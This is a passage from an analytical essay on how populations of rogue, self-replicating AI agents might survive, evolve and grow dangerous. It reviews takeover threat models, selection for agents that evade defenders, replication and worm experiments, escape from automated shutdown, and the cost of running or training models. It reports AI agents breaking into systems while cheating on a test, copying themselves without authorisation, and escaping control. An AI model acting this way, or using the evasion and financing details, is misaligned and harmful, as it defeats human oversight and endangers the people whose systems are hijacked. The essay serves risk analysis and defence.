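It would also be hard for a rogue population to reach these numbers by itself. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could run at most ten of Karnofsky's copies, so 300 million copies would need at least 30 million such chips. In his main scenario, humans supply the hardware because running AIs is profitable, and the AIs mostly behave until they see a chance to win. Until then they are authorised systems, so his argument resembles Ngo's worry about AIs inside institutions. If Karnofsky is right, several hundred million cooperating AIs would be enough, but his estimate doesn't give a minimum, and a much smaller number might be enough too.

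He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. Plenty of computing power would be available there to any AI that got loose, so he describes this world, in a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit human allies and make money to rent more servers. In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, such an AI succeeds often enough alone that its population has no critical size to cross.

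Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in January 2026. He pictured powerful AI as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners and wrote, as Fortune reported, that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. But the AI he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* is more skilled than the most capable humans at everything a person can do through a computer, so his argument depends on ability as well as numbers.

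Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which he thought the agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He wrote that within 6–12 months, a swarm as misaligned as those agents but more capable might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the warning on 12 September, so the earliest date for such a takeover would be around March 2027.

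Amodei wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposes that they give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators this access. Crawley and Tanaka would add their limits on the number of agents to his limits on capability.

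Amodei's swarm need not be larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. A botnet can contain far more computers than there are agents controlling it, because a hijacked home router or office computer can be useful without running a model. A few hundred agents might direct millions of machines. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be hundreds of times California's threshold for a catastrophe, though still less than Sourbut's figure for the annual global cost of cybercrime. The word "persistent" may matter more than the dollar figure, since a botnet that nobody could remove would cross the danger threshold even if the number of agents behind it never grew.

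## The views that survival alone, or capability alone, is the threshold

Some people think a rogue AI population becomes dangerous once it can survive everything its opponents are willing to try, because it will then have time to become stronger. They would worry about a botnet that nobody could remove, even if it did little damage at first. Others think the danger depends on how capable the model is, since a sufficiently capable AI could start from a few machines and obtain everything else it needed. On both views, the number of agents and the money they hold are the wrong things to measure.

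### The point of no return

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie imagined that someone had released or leaked a model that could earn enough to pay for its own computing and adapt to avoid detection. If a GPU costs $1 an hour to rent, an agent that steadily earns more than that can pay for itself and eventually for a second agent. By then people would have shared the weights over file-sharing networks, so nobody could delete every copy. Restarting all the machines at the large cloud companies would not be enough, because agents could lie dormant on private computers, or somebody could download the weights and start them again. Governments could try to shut down the internet, but the world's logistics depend on it, so cities would eventually starve.

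Segerie expected the number of agents to level off and didn't think the level mattered much. He compared the population to an endemic virus, which needs to persist in only one place to spread again. The comparison assumes that a few survivors can rebuild the population. If the agents had a critical population size, as Crawley and Tanaka suggest they might, the last few would usually die out.

His 60% estimate for a gradual loss of control applies only to agents with "full adaptation", which could, for instance, change their weights slightly so that a search for the original file's digital fingerprint would miss them. He expected the earliest rogue agents to be much dumber than this and thought people might manage to stop them if they disrupted society enough, but he found the generation after them terrifying.

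### How selection would change the agents

Segerie's step from survival to loss of control depends on natural selection. He took the argument from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks (2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution of any kind:

- variation, meaning that the agents differ, for example in their goals or their skill at planning;
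- retention, meaning that new agents resemble the ones they came from;
- differential fitness, meaning that some kinds of agent spread faster than others.

If all three conditions hold, the kinds of agent that spread faster become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. Hendrycks expects these to be "selfish" agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads their own kind at the expense of others, even if they have no selfish intentions. An agent that will never break the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, so the less scrupulous agent does better whenever a crime would benefit it.

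Hendrycks wrote mainly about AIs that companies and armed forces choose to use, but his argument is simpler for a rogue population. Suppose that 10 agents out of 1,000 happen to be careful about hiding. Each agent adds an average of 0.2 new ones a month, which inherit its habits. Defenders catch 30% of the ordinary agents each month but only 10% of the careful ones, so the ordinary agents decline by 10% a month while the careful ones increase by 10%. The total falls to about 177 after 23 months, and anyone watching only that number would think the defenders were winning, but by then half of the agents are careful. After four years the population is back to nearly 1,000, almost all of them careful.

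The population in this example changes because the defenders remove the agents that are easiest to catch, not because any individual agent learns. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, which summarises a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps an agent escape that control. The whole population would still shrink if the defenders found a method that caught even the careful agents at a rate of 25% a month.

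Selection also requires differences between agents. Computers copy files exactly, so those differences would have to come from changes to the agents' instructions, memories, tools or weights. Experiments suggest that changes to the instructions can be enough. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), researchers started with 20 agents that sold answers to arithmetic problems, each with a slightly altered version of the same instructions. They replaced agents that went bankrupt with altered copies of agents from among the five most profitable. The agents developed undesirable traits that nobody had directly rewarded. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that revised their own strategies under competition drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies would have remained viable. In the market experiment, however, the researchers copied the agents and decided what counted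 as success, whereas a rogue population would have to copy itself while people hunted it.

### Whether evolution would be fast enough

Ngo called the selection argument fairly weak. Segerie agreed with him that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, but expected the programmers who improve open-weight models to supply many of the changes. Hendrycks answered differently, arguing that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years. A human generation takes decades, whereas several generations of AI might fit into a few minutes.

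That probably overstates the speed for rogue agents. A generation can be as short as the time it takes to copy a program, but selection for hiding works only as fast as defenders catch the agents that hide badly. If catching them takes a month on average, copying every minute won't speed up selection much.

In 2023 an economist at the blog Marginal Revolution complained that a formal model would have been more useful than Hendrycks's string of verbal arguments. Lo and Zhao (2026) have since built one in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, which compares three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. If agents only inherit fixed behaviour, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare. The example above shows the same effect, since careful agents need about 23 months to become half of the population if they start as ten in 1,000, but about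 34 months if they start as one in 1,000. If agents can learn and pass on what they have learned, the speed of adaptation no longer depends on how rare the best behaviour was at the start. Adaptation is faster still if they also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, provided they learn effectively enough.

This is good evidence against the objection that evolution is too slow, but it creates a different problem for Segerie's argument. Deliberate design is fast because somebody chooses the goal, and that goal may not be survival. In Lo and Zhao's model, when agents test their variants against the wrong target, searching harder only gets them to the wrong behaviour sooner. A programmer who shrinks an open-weight model to fit on a laptop wants a cheap assistant, not one that resists shutdown. A rogue population could run more agents with the smaller model, but they would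 be no more evasive.

The two processes could still work together. Programmers might release hundreds of variants for their own reasons, and rogue agents might try many of them. The variants that happened to be best at staying hidden would then become more common. This seems the most plausible version of the argument, although people would have more time than if the agents redesigned themselves.

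### Whether survival would lead to disaster

The philosopher Maarten Boudry is one of the main critics of Hendrycks's argument, but he accepts much of it for rogue agents. He distinguishes domesticated AIs, whose reproduction people control, from feral ones that reproduce without supervision. Developers breed today's AIs to be obedient and helpful, so he doesn't expect them to evolve a drive for dominance. But in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he finds it plausible that some AIs will go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose, and thinks they would probably be very hard to stamp out.

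Boudry disagrees with Segerie about what would happen next. Computer viruses are the closest thing we have to feral AIs, and some of them alter their own code to evade antivirus software. Defenders have fought them for decades without eliminating them, but the outcome has not been truly catastrophic. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Boudry expects a similar arms race with feral AIs, in which obedient AIs would help to hunt them down.

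The history of computer viruses is the best evidence against the view that survival alone is the threshold. Populations of hostile programs have lasted for decades while life has gone on mostly as normal. Like the story of the Morris worm, this is weaker evidence about AI agents, because they are far more adaptable. Boudry also admits that early humans, who wiped out several species of large animals, are an exception to his point about parasites. He replies that those animals were dumb, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones.

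Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that in tests, models have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the machines around them. They think governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because waiting for obvious signs could be fatal. They have also argued that a population which copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that humans need to survive. That would follow if the population kept growing, but defenders or a shortage of machines might keep it too small to do so. Boudry objects to their appeal to precaution, which he thinks has done great harm in debates over nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In *What Does AI Want?*, he nonetheless endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

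Selection would also depend on how agents die. If most of them run out of money, it favours those that earn well, some of which might sell honest work, but if defenders shut most of them down, it favours those that hide. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that selection can favour AIs that help humans, as long as the AIs need people to restore them after failures and people mainly restore the helpful ones. The effect disappears once AIs can restore themselves well enough. People would be unlikely to restore rogue agents they are trying to destroy, so Segerie's pessimism about how such agents would behave seems reasonable, even if his 60% is little more than a guess.

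### Capability in place of size and wealth

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the capability view furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. In their view, it could start without an army or a fortune and acquire what it needed. Skilled people who start with nothing already manage to obtain money, computers and human helpers, so a far more skilled AI should be able to do the same. If that is right, a population's size and wealth are mostly consequences of its capability, and we would learn little about the danger from measuring them until it was too late.

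In a scenario exercise in Washington, for example, a group that included well-known AI researchers and former government officials played through a version of *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form of how AI might escape human control. An AI went rogue so conspicuously that governments agreed to shut it down internationally and unplug the servers. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most participants agreed that it would probably find a way to expand and outmanoeuvre everyone, and one later said that they had lost.

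The exercise is more informative about governments than about AI. It suggests that even a cooperative shutdown might take months, which is long enough for a copy to escape. But the participants judged that the AI's recovery would succeed without playing it out, so the exercise offers little evidence to anyone who doubts that a superintelligence could recover from such a position.

The defenders in the game had also switched off the AIs that might have competed with the rogue one. The participant who described the exercise thought the outcome could depend critically on whether such AIs were available and allowed to act quickly enough. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that if people learn to align AIs, the aligned ones could copy any strategy a rogue AI might use. The contest would then depend largely on which side had more resources. So capability can make up for a lack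 of size and wealth against much weaker opponents, but size and wealth matter again when the two sides are about equally capable.

### What intelligence cannot replace

Hardware is the most obvious limit. If a superintelligence needed 1,000 times as much computing as the human-level AI in Karnofsky's estimate, one copy would take about 100 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it escaped to a few computers with eight such chips between them, it would need twelve and a half days to do the thinking it could do in one day on 100 chips, even if its weights fitted into their memory. It might still outwit its pursuers, but it would have lost much of its advantage in speed, and getting more chips would expose it to detection.

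Some knowledge also has to come from experiments. An AI could design thousands of possible pathogens or machines on a computer and still not know which would work. Someone would have to build and test them, and intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. In one fictional scenario of an AI takeover, the AI gets human scientists to test its biological weapon by convincing them that the tests are research into Alzheimer's disease. It also does most of its self-improvement inside the company that built it, where it has far more computing power than its escaped copies. In another scenario, the AI raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme and takes over a billion devices. These stories aren't evidence of what would really happen, but even people who imagine an overwhelmingly capable AI usually give it hardware, money and human help before it wins.

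None of this sets a minimum size, because a more capable AI might need fewer experiments, run on less hardware and persuade people more easily. These points do mean, however, that there would probably be a period when the AI was highly capable but had too few resources to win. Boudry thinks a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond, which he considers very implausible. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that an AI clever enough to win would also know how to avoid attention until it was ready. Much of their disagreement is about how long this period would last and whether anyone would notice the AI during it.

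Boudry also doubts that a capable AI would want power. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that none of the pressures now shaping AI would produce a desire to dominate. These arguments are a reason to expect fewer AIs to go rogue, but they are less reassuring about those that do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and they needed no general wish for power to break into another company's systems.

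### Where the predictions differ

Suppose defenders find and shut down 9,900 out of 10,000 rogue agents. If the population has a critical size of several hundred, the remaining 100 will probably die out. If Segerie is right, those 100 are likely to be the hardest to find, and at a growth rate of 10% a month they would grow back to 10,000 in about four years. If only capability matters, the shutdown makes little difference, because weak agents are a nuisance at either number and 100 superintelligent agents could be as dangerous as 10,000.

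The two views also differ on how much warning to expect. If selection is the danger, it should show gradually, for example in defenders having to work harder each year to remove the same share of the agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. They would check whether the system can start new copies, whether changes to its instructions or memory persist, how new variations arise, what determines which ones spread, and what the system can reach outside itself. A weak model could fail such a check. On the capability view, the danger could arrive with a single new model, and years of watching weaker agents might give no warning of it.

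Segerie's argument is therefore a reason to stop even fairly weak agents from establishing themselves, and Yudkowsky and Soares's is a reason not to build the most capable models at all. The dangers could also combine. If a population of weak agents had survived for years and somebody then released a much better open-weight model, the agents could download it the same day, though they might lack the hardware to run it.

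## What tests show about copying, earning and persisting

Weak agents could wait for a better model only if they survived until it arrived, and researchers have been testing the skills they would need to survive. In controlled environments, agents can now break into a machine, copy a model onto it and start the copy. It is much less clear whether the copies could support themselves while people tried to remove them.

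### The 2025 baseline

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests that splits replication into four abilities: getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping control of the machines for long periods. It tests these abilities with 20 families of tasks, using simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies where possible.

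The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. The scoring was generous, because the score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds only once in 15 tries would still score about 50%. This scoring seems fair for opening an account, which an agent can retry, but less fair for stealing weights, where a failed attempt might alert the owner.

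*RepliBench* found that the models were good at renting suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at an identity check that required a fake ID and a matching selfie, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The paper concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving rapidly.

AISI tested each part of replication separately. If a model can't do one of the necessary parts, it probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

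### Copying a model from start to finish

In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models on copying themselves as a single task, and 11 succeeded. The models already had access to the machine they were copying to, so they didn't have to break in.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, describes tests that added a break-in to the copying task. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application, take control of the server behind it, copy a model and its supporting software across, and get the copy to answer questions. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, managed this in 2 of 36 runs, or 6%. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed it in 29 of 36, or 81%.

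Success rose from 6% to 81% within a year, but the agents copied a version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen rather than themselves, because Anthropic keeps its weights private. The percentages also leave out runs in which a model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused four times, but it lowers the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which refused 46 times, from 33% to 15%.

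The improvement came mostly from the newer model being much better at moving a very large file and setting up software on an unfamiliar machine. Better hacking contributed little, because Opus 4 already took full control of the server in all 36 runs. However, Opus 4 transferred the weights in only eight of those runs and had a working copy in two.

Some open-weight models copied themselves. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) succeeded in 19% of runs, and a newer one with only 27 billion succeeded in 33%.

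All of this happened in an easy environment. Each server had a single simple flaw and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a real company would probably have. Anyone who exploited the flaw could get the server's login details, which is rare in practice. The instructions named the server to attack, and it always had suitable GPUs. Palisade's researchers think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

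### Why one copy is not a population

A copy that only answers questions doesn't help the population grow. To do that, a copy has to repeat the whole copying task, earn enough to pay for its hardware or use hardware that somebody else pays for, and avoid removal long enough to leave at least one successor on average.

Palisade's researchers tested whether copies could repeat the task. A copy of the larger Qwen model successfully attacked a second server in 9% of runs, and a copy on that server successfully attacked a third in 6%. The 6% figure excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 327 of 421, but anyone with the weights can train such refusals away.

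At a success rate of 6%, an agent needs about 17 attempts to make one successor on average. It would probably have time for them, since a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes and a 2024 security report that the researchers cite gives a median of ten days for companies to notice an intrusion. The agent could also try the same server again after a failure. But each successor needs another badly guarded server with the right GPUs, and only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have those GPUs.

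In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter model one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and then to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. The researchers then stopped it. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but gives little evidence of how often one would succeed.

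Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, ran a longer test of a worm they had built. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It spread to 20.4 machines on average, or 62% of the network, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. Going from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling roughly every day and a half. The worm also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended.

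However, the researchers had deliberately given the network common flaws. Only the captured machines with GPUs could run the model, and copies on smaller devices had to send their questions to those machines. The number of infected machines therefore overstates what the worm could do if defenders found the few with GPUs.

### Spreading through household devices

Anthropic has studied whether a rogue AI population could run without powerful machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a 9-billion-parameter model could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. Writing a thousand-word plan at that speed would take about an hour, and each additional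 agent run this way would need another 15 boxes.

The researchers then tested whether models could spread across eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence.

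This was still some way from a self-sustaining population. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the devices had an open connection that required no login, and that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Switching off that server would presumably have stopped the spread. Anthropic's researchers described the result as an upper bound on real-world success and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

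Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, complained that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents and that their instructions told them to spread. This is a good reason not to treat the test as evidence that models would spread unprompted. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, even though models' scores on its measure of that ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. But a criminal could give an agent the same instructions. Kurtzer's other complaint, about the missing login, seems more damaging, because a real population would have to get past logins.

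Zhou and Freeman roughly estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had already copied itself from start to finish in May, but onto servers with powerful GPUs. Small models may therefore be closer to spreading through data centres than through televisions, even though televisions are much easier to find.

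Small models also did better when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A population might therefore become more capable as it spread, without any change to the models' weights.

### Earning a living

In AISI's tests, agents sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed the identity check, which suggested that they would need human help to use ordinary banks. AISI expected later models to do much better at the check because image generation was improving quickly, so by late 2026 the failure is only weak evidence that agents still need that help.

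The copying tests by Palisade, the Toronto group and Anthropic did not require the agents to earn money. An agent that rented its own GPU would have to pay $1 to $2 an hour for one that can run the smaller Qwen models. The Toronto worm avoided this cost by using captured machines, which works only while it keeps finding suitable ones and their owners don't take them back.

### Outlasting removal

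The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested agents under direct pressure to survive. In the test, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each agent ran a service on a cluster of computers while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The agent was instructed to keep the service available, but not to copy itself. To succeed, it had to start a new, separate group of copies that the process would not shut down.

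Of the 21 model versions tested, 18 started new copies in at least some runs, but only seven ever escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of runs. Some models kept adding copies to the group that the process was shrinking, and others kept creating copies they didn't need after escaping. A real population that did this would waste computing power and be easier to notice.

The models in this test date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. But the agents already controlled the cluster, and their opponent was a simple program that did not look for escaped copies. A human defender who found one copy would probably search for others.

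Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the Toronto worm no tools for covering its tracks, so that their work would be less useful to criminals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. The paper accepts that a widely spread worm might keep running after its creator had gone, but notes that defenders could still block its routes by isolating machines, cancelling passwords and fixing flaws.

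Household devices might be a better place to hide, since hardly anyone inspects a TV box. Anthropic's researchers thought a population on such devices would double every few days. If it doubled every three days with no losses, one infected device would become a million in about two months. To stop the growth, people would have to clean or unplug about a fifth of the infected devices every day. The researchers want manufacturers and others to make devices harder to infect, but they also advise preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

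The Toronto experiment came closest to testing the survival threshold as a whole, because its copies repeated the task for several generations and supplied their own computing power. But the network was deliberately vulnerable, and the copies didn't have to hide. None of these experiments measured a realistic loss rate, so we can't tell from them whether a population would reach the threshold.

### Are the files too big to move unnoticed?

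Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, doubts that copies could spread quietly. Responding to Palisade's results, he said that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain" (quoted in Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). The larger Qwen model in those tests is about 119 gigabytes, and sending it would fully occupy a one-gigabit-per-second connection for about 16 minutes.

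That would stand out in an ordinary office, but an ordinary office has few machines that could run the model. Places with enough GPUs are often places where people move large models every day. Palisade's researchers also found that the agents used several methods of transfer, and sometimes downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending them from the infected machine. A defender who watched for only one kind of traffic could miss the others.

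Smaller models weaken the objection further. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded more often than the one more than four times its size, and its file would be about 14 gigabytes if compressed to four bits per parameter. Compression might make it less capable, though, and a model shrunk too far becomes useless for this purpose. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model, in a 768-megabyte file, on the cheap computer that controls his lights. Given a list of three devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist. Nobody would notice a file that small crossing a network, but a model that makes such mistakes is unlikely to break into other computers.

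O'Reilly's objection is strongest for frontier-class models. According to Nolan, some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file for a model that size would be about 40 times as large as Palisade's and take 11 hours to send over the same connection.

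## Illicit income and stolen computing power against the cost of frontier models

Moving a frontier-class model takes hours, but running it is a continuing expense. Whether crime could cover that expense depends on what the agents are trying to do. Running one copy costs millions of dollars a year. Running thousands of agents costs hundreds of millions, and so does training a comparable model once. Keeping pace with the leading developers' research costs tens of billions.

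### Running one copy

In the 2024 debate between Segerie and Ngo, one participant estimated what hardware a very large escaped model might need. They assumed a model of 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, spread over 20 machines with eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs) apiece. Each machine would do its part of the calculation and pass the result to the next. The connections between machines would have to carry about a gigabyte per second, which the participant thought was borderline but would probably work.

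Those 160 GPUs provide 1.4 million GPU-hours a year. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the rent is $2.8 to $4.2 million.

Prices have gone up since then. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and providers had no GPUs left to rent on demand. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 an hour at the smaller providers Runpod and Lambda and $6.88 for on-demand rental at Amazon. At those prices, 160 GPUs cost $5.6 to $9.6 million a year. Rogue agents might struggle to get the cheaper long contracts, since providers have more reason to check who signs them.

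However, many agents can share the same copy of a model. The participant's set-up could process perhaps 15,000 tokens a second. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. At that rate, the set-up could serve about 400 agents if they only wrote. They also have to read, which uses capacity, so 100 may be more realistic. If 100 agents split an annual bill of $5.6 million, each would pay $56,000 a year, or $6.40 an hour.

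A lone agent would have to pay the whole $5.6 million. A population that rents hardware for its own frontier-class model can therefore have a critical size even if its agents share only the rent. If each agent brings in $80,000 a year, it takes 70 agents to cover the rent.

A small group could avoid this by buying access from the model's developer. Epoch AI mentions reports that Apple lets some engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. At the prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, that buys about 5 million output tokens, enough for one agent to write 58 tokens a second continuously. This would cost about $110,000 a year, which is more per agent but requires far less money upfront. However, the developer can see what the agent is doing and cut it off.

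Using a smaller model saves much more money than negotiating a lower rental price. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, has 1 trillion parameters and takes up 500 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. It would just fit on one machine with eight H100s, which rents for about $280,000 a year at $3.99 per GPU-hour. The model that fits on one machine next year will probably be better, because the cost of any given level of capability keeps falling.

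### Running many, and the break-even rule

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion. A population that uses a cheaper model could therefore run at least ten times as many agents on the same hardware.

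Renting chips would still be expensive. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 could in theory serve about 870 users at once before adding more stopped increasing its total output. If each request contains 25,000 tokens, as agents' requests often do, the limit falls to about 130. Even at the H100's price of $3.99 per chip-hour, the rack would cost $2.5 million a year, or about $19,000 for each of 130 agents. So 10,000 agents would cost roughly $190 million a year on Kimi and $560 million on the frontier-class model.

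A population can grow from its earnings only if the average agent earns more than it costs to run. It also has to earn enough to replace the agents it loses. Suppose an agent costs $4,700 a month to run, starting another one costs $5,000, and defenders remove a fifth of the agents every month. Then:

- an agent that earns $4,700 a month breaks even, but leaves nothing to replace losses, so the population shrinks by 20% a month;
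- at $5,700, each agent has $1,000 left over, which pays for 0.2 new agents, and the population holds steady;
- at $6,200, each agent pays for 0.3 new ones, and the population grows by 10% a month.

In this example, raising earnings by less than 9% turns a population that only survives into one that more than triples in a year. A rise in GPU prices could have the opposite effect just as suddenly. The imaginary fraudsters in the first section each made $500 a month, which was enough only because they ran on other people's servers. Renting a GPU at $1 an hour would have cost each of them $730 a month.

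Nobody knows what a rogue agent would earn, and the philosopher Toby Ord found that most people he asked had little idea even what an AI agent costs for an hour of software work. Competition is likely to keep profit margins thin. Li and Bye are unsure whether demand for agents' work will grow as fast as the supply. If it doesn't, customers will be able to hire legitimate agents for little more than they cost to run, and rogue agents that pay extra for their computing would lose money on honest work.

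Crime might pay better than legal work, because legitimate agents would mostly refuse to do it. But human criminals can run open-weight models too. If a scam is profitable for a rogue agent, it's probably profitable for a gang with the same model, and the gang doesn't have to hide that its software is running.

### Training a model and keeping pace

Copying someone else's weights costs almost nothing compared with training a model. To estimate the cost of training, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

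cost = [operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)] × price per GPU-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice, and is usually assumed to be between 15% and 35%. At 25% utilisation and a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, SB 53's threshold for a "frontier" model, would take 112 million GPU-hours. That costs about $260 million at the one-year contract price from March 2026 and $450 million at $3.99 an hour. The 160 GPUs that could run the 10-trillion-parameter model would need 80 years for the training. To finish in 100 days, the agents would need about 47,000 GPUs with fast connections between them, which would be difficult to rent anonymously.

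Estimates for real models are similar. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) puts the cost of the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

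The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. The $500 million OpenAI spent on final training was a tenth of the $5 billion it spent on computing for research and development that year. The rest went on experiments, training data generated by AI, models it never released and other research. A population with $500 million could therefore afford to train a frontier-class model only if it already knew how.

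Rogue agents could learn a good deal from other developers, which makes the cost of experimentation less of an obstacle. Denain and Wu also looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over about a year. Their final runs took 23% and 12% of that, or around $30 million each, which a very successful gang could afford. Anthropic says MiniMax also learned from Claude, a competitor's model, by extracting more than 13 million exchanges, and rogue agents could try the same thing. But Denain and Wu found only inconclusive evidence that followers can skip much of the experimentation, since Z.ai divided its spending in much the same way as OpenAI.

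A rogue population would also have little reason to train its own model, because Chinese developers publish many of theirs. The agents could download for free the result of Z.ai's $216 million in spending. Training their own would make sense mainly if they wanted a model that nobody publishes, such as one that is especially good at hiding.

Keeping pace with frontier developers would cost much more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is close to $40 billion a year, and its spending is quadrupling annually. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving customers. If Anthropic's split is similar, it spends about $20 billion a year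 on computing for research.

The agents might use their computing power more cleverly than Anthropic does, but Anthropic has AI researchers too. Buying the hardware would be no easier than renting it. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), even the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs much more than their profits and perhaps more than they can raise by themselves. Developers can borrow against future revenue, however, which a rogue population would find difficult.

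### What crime brings in

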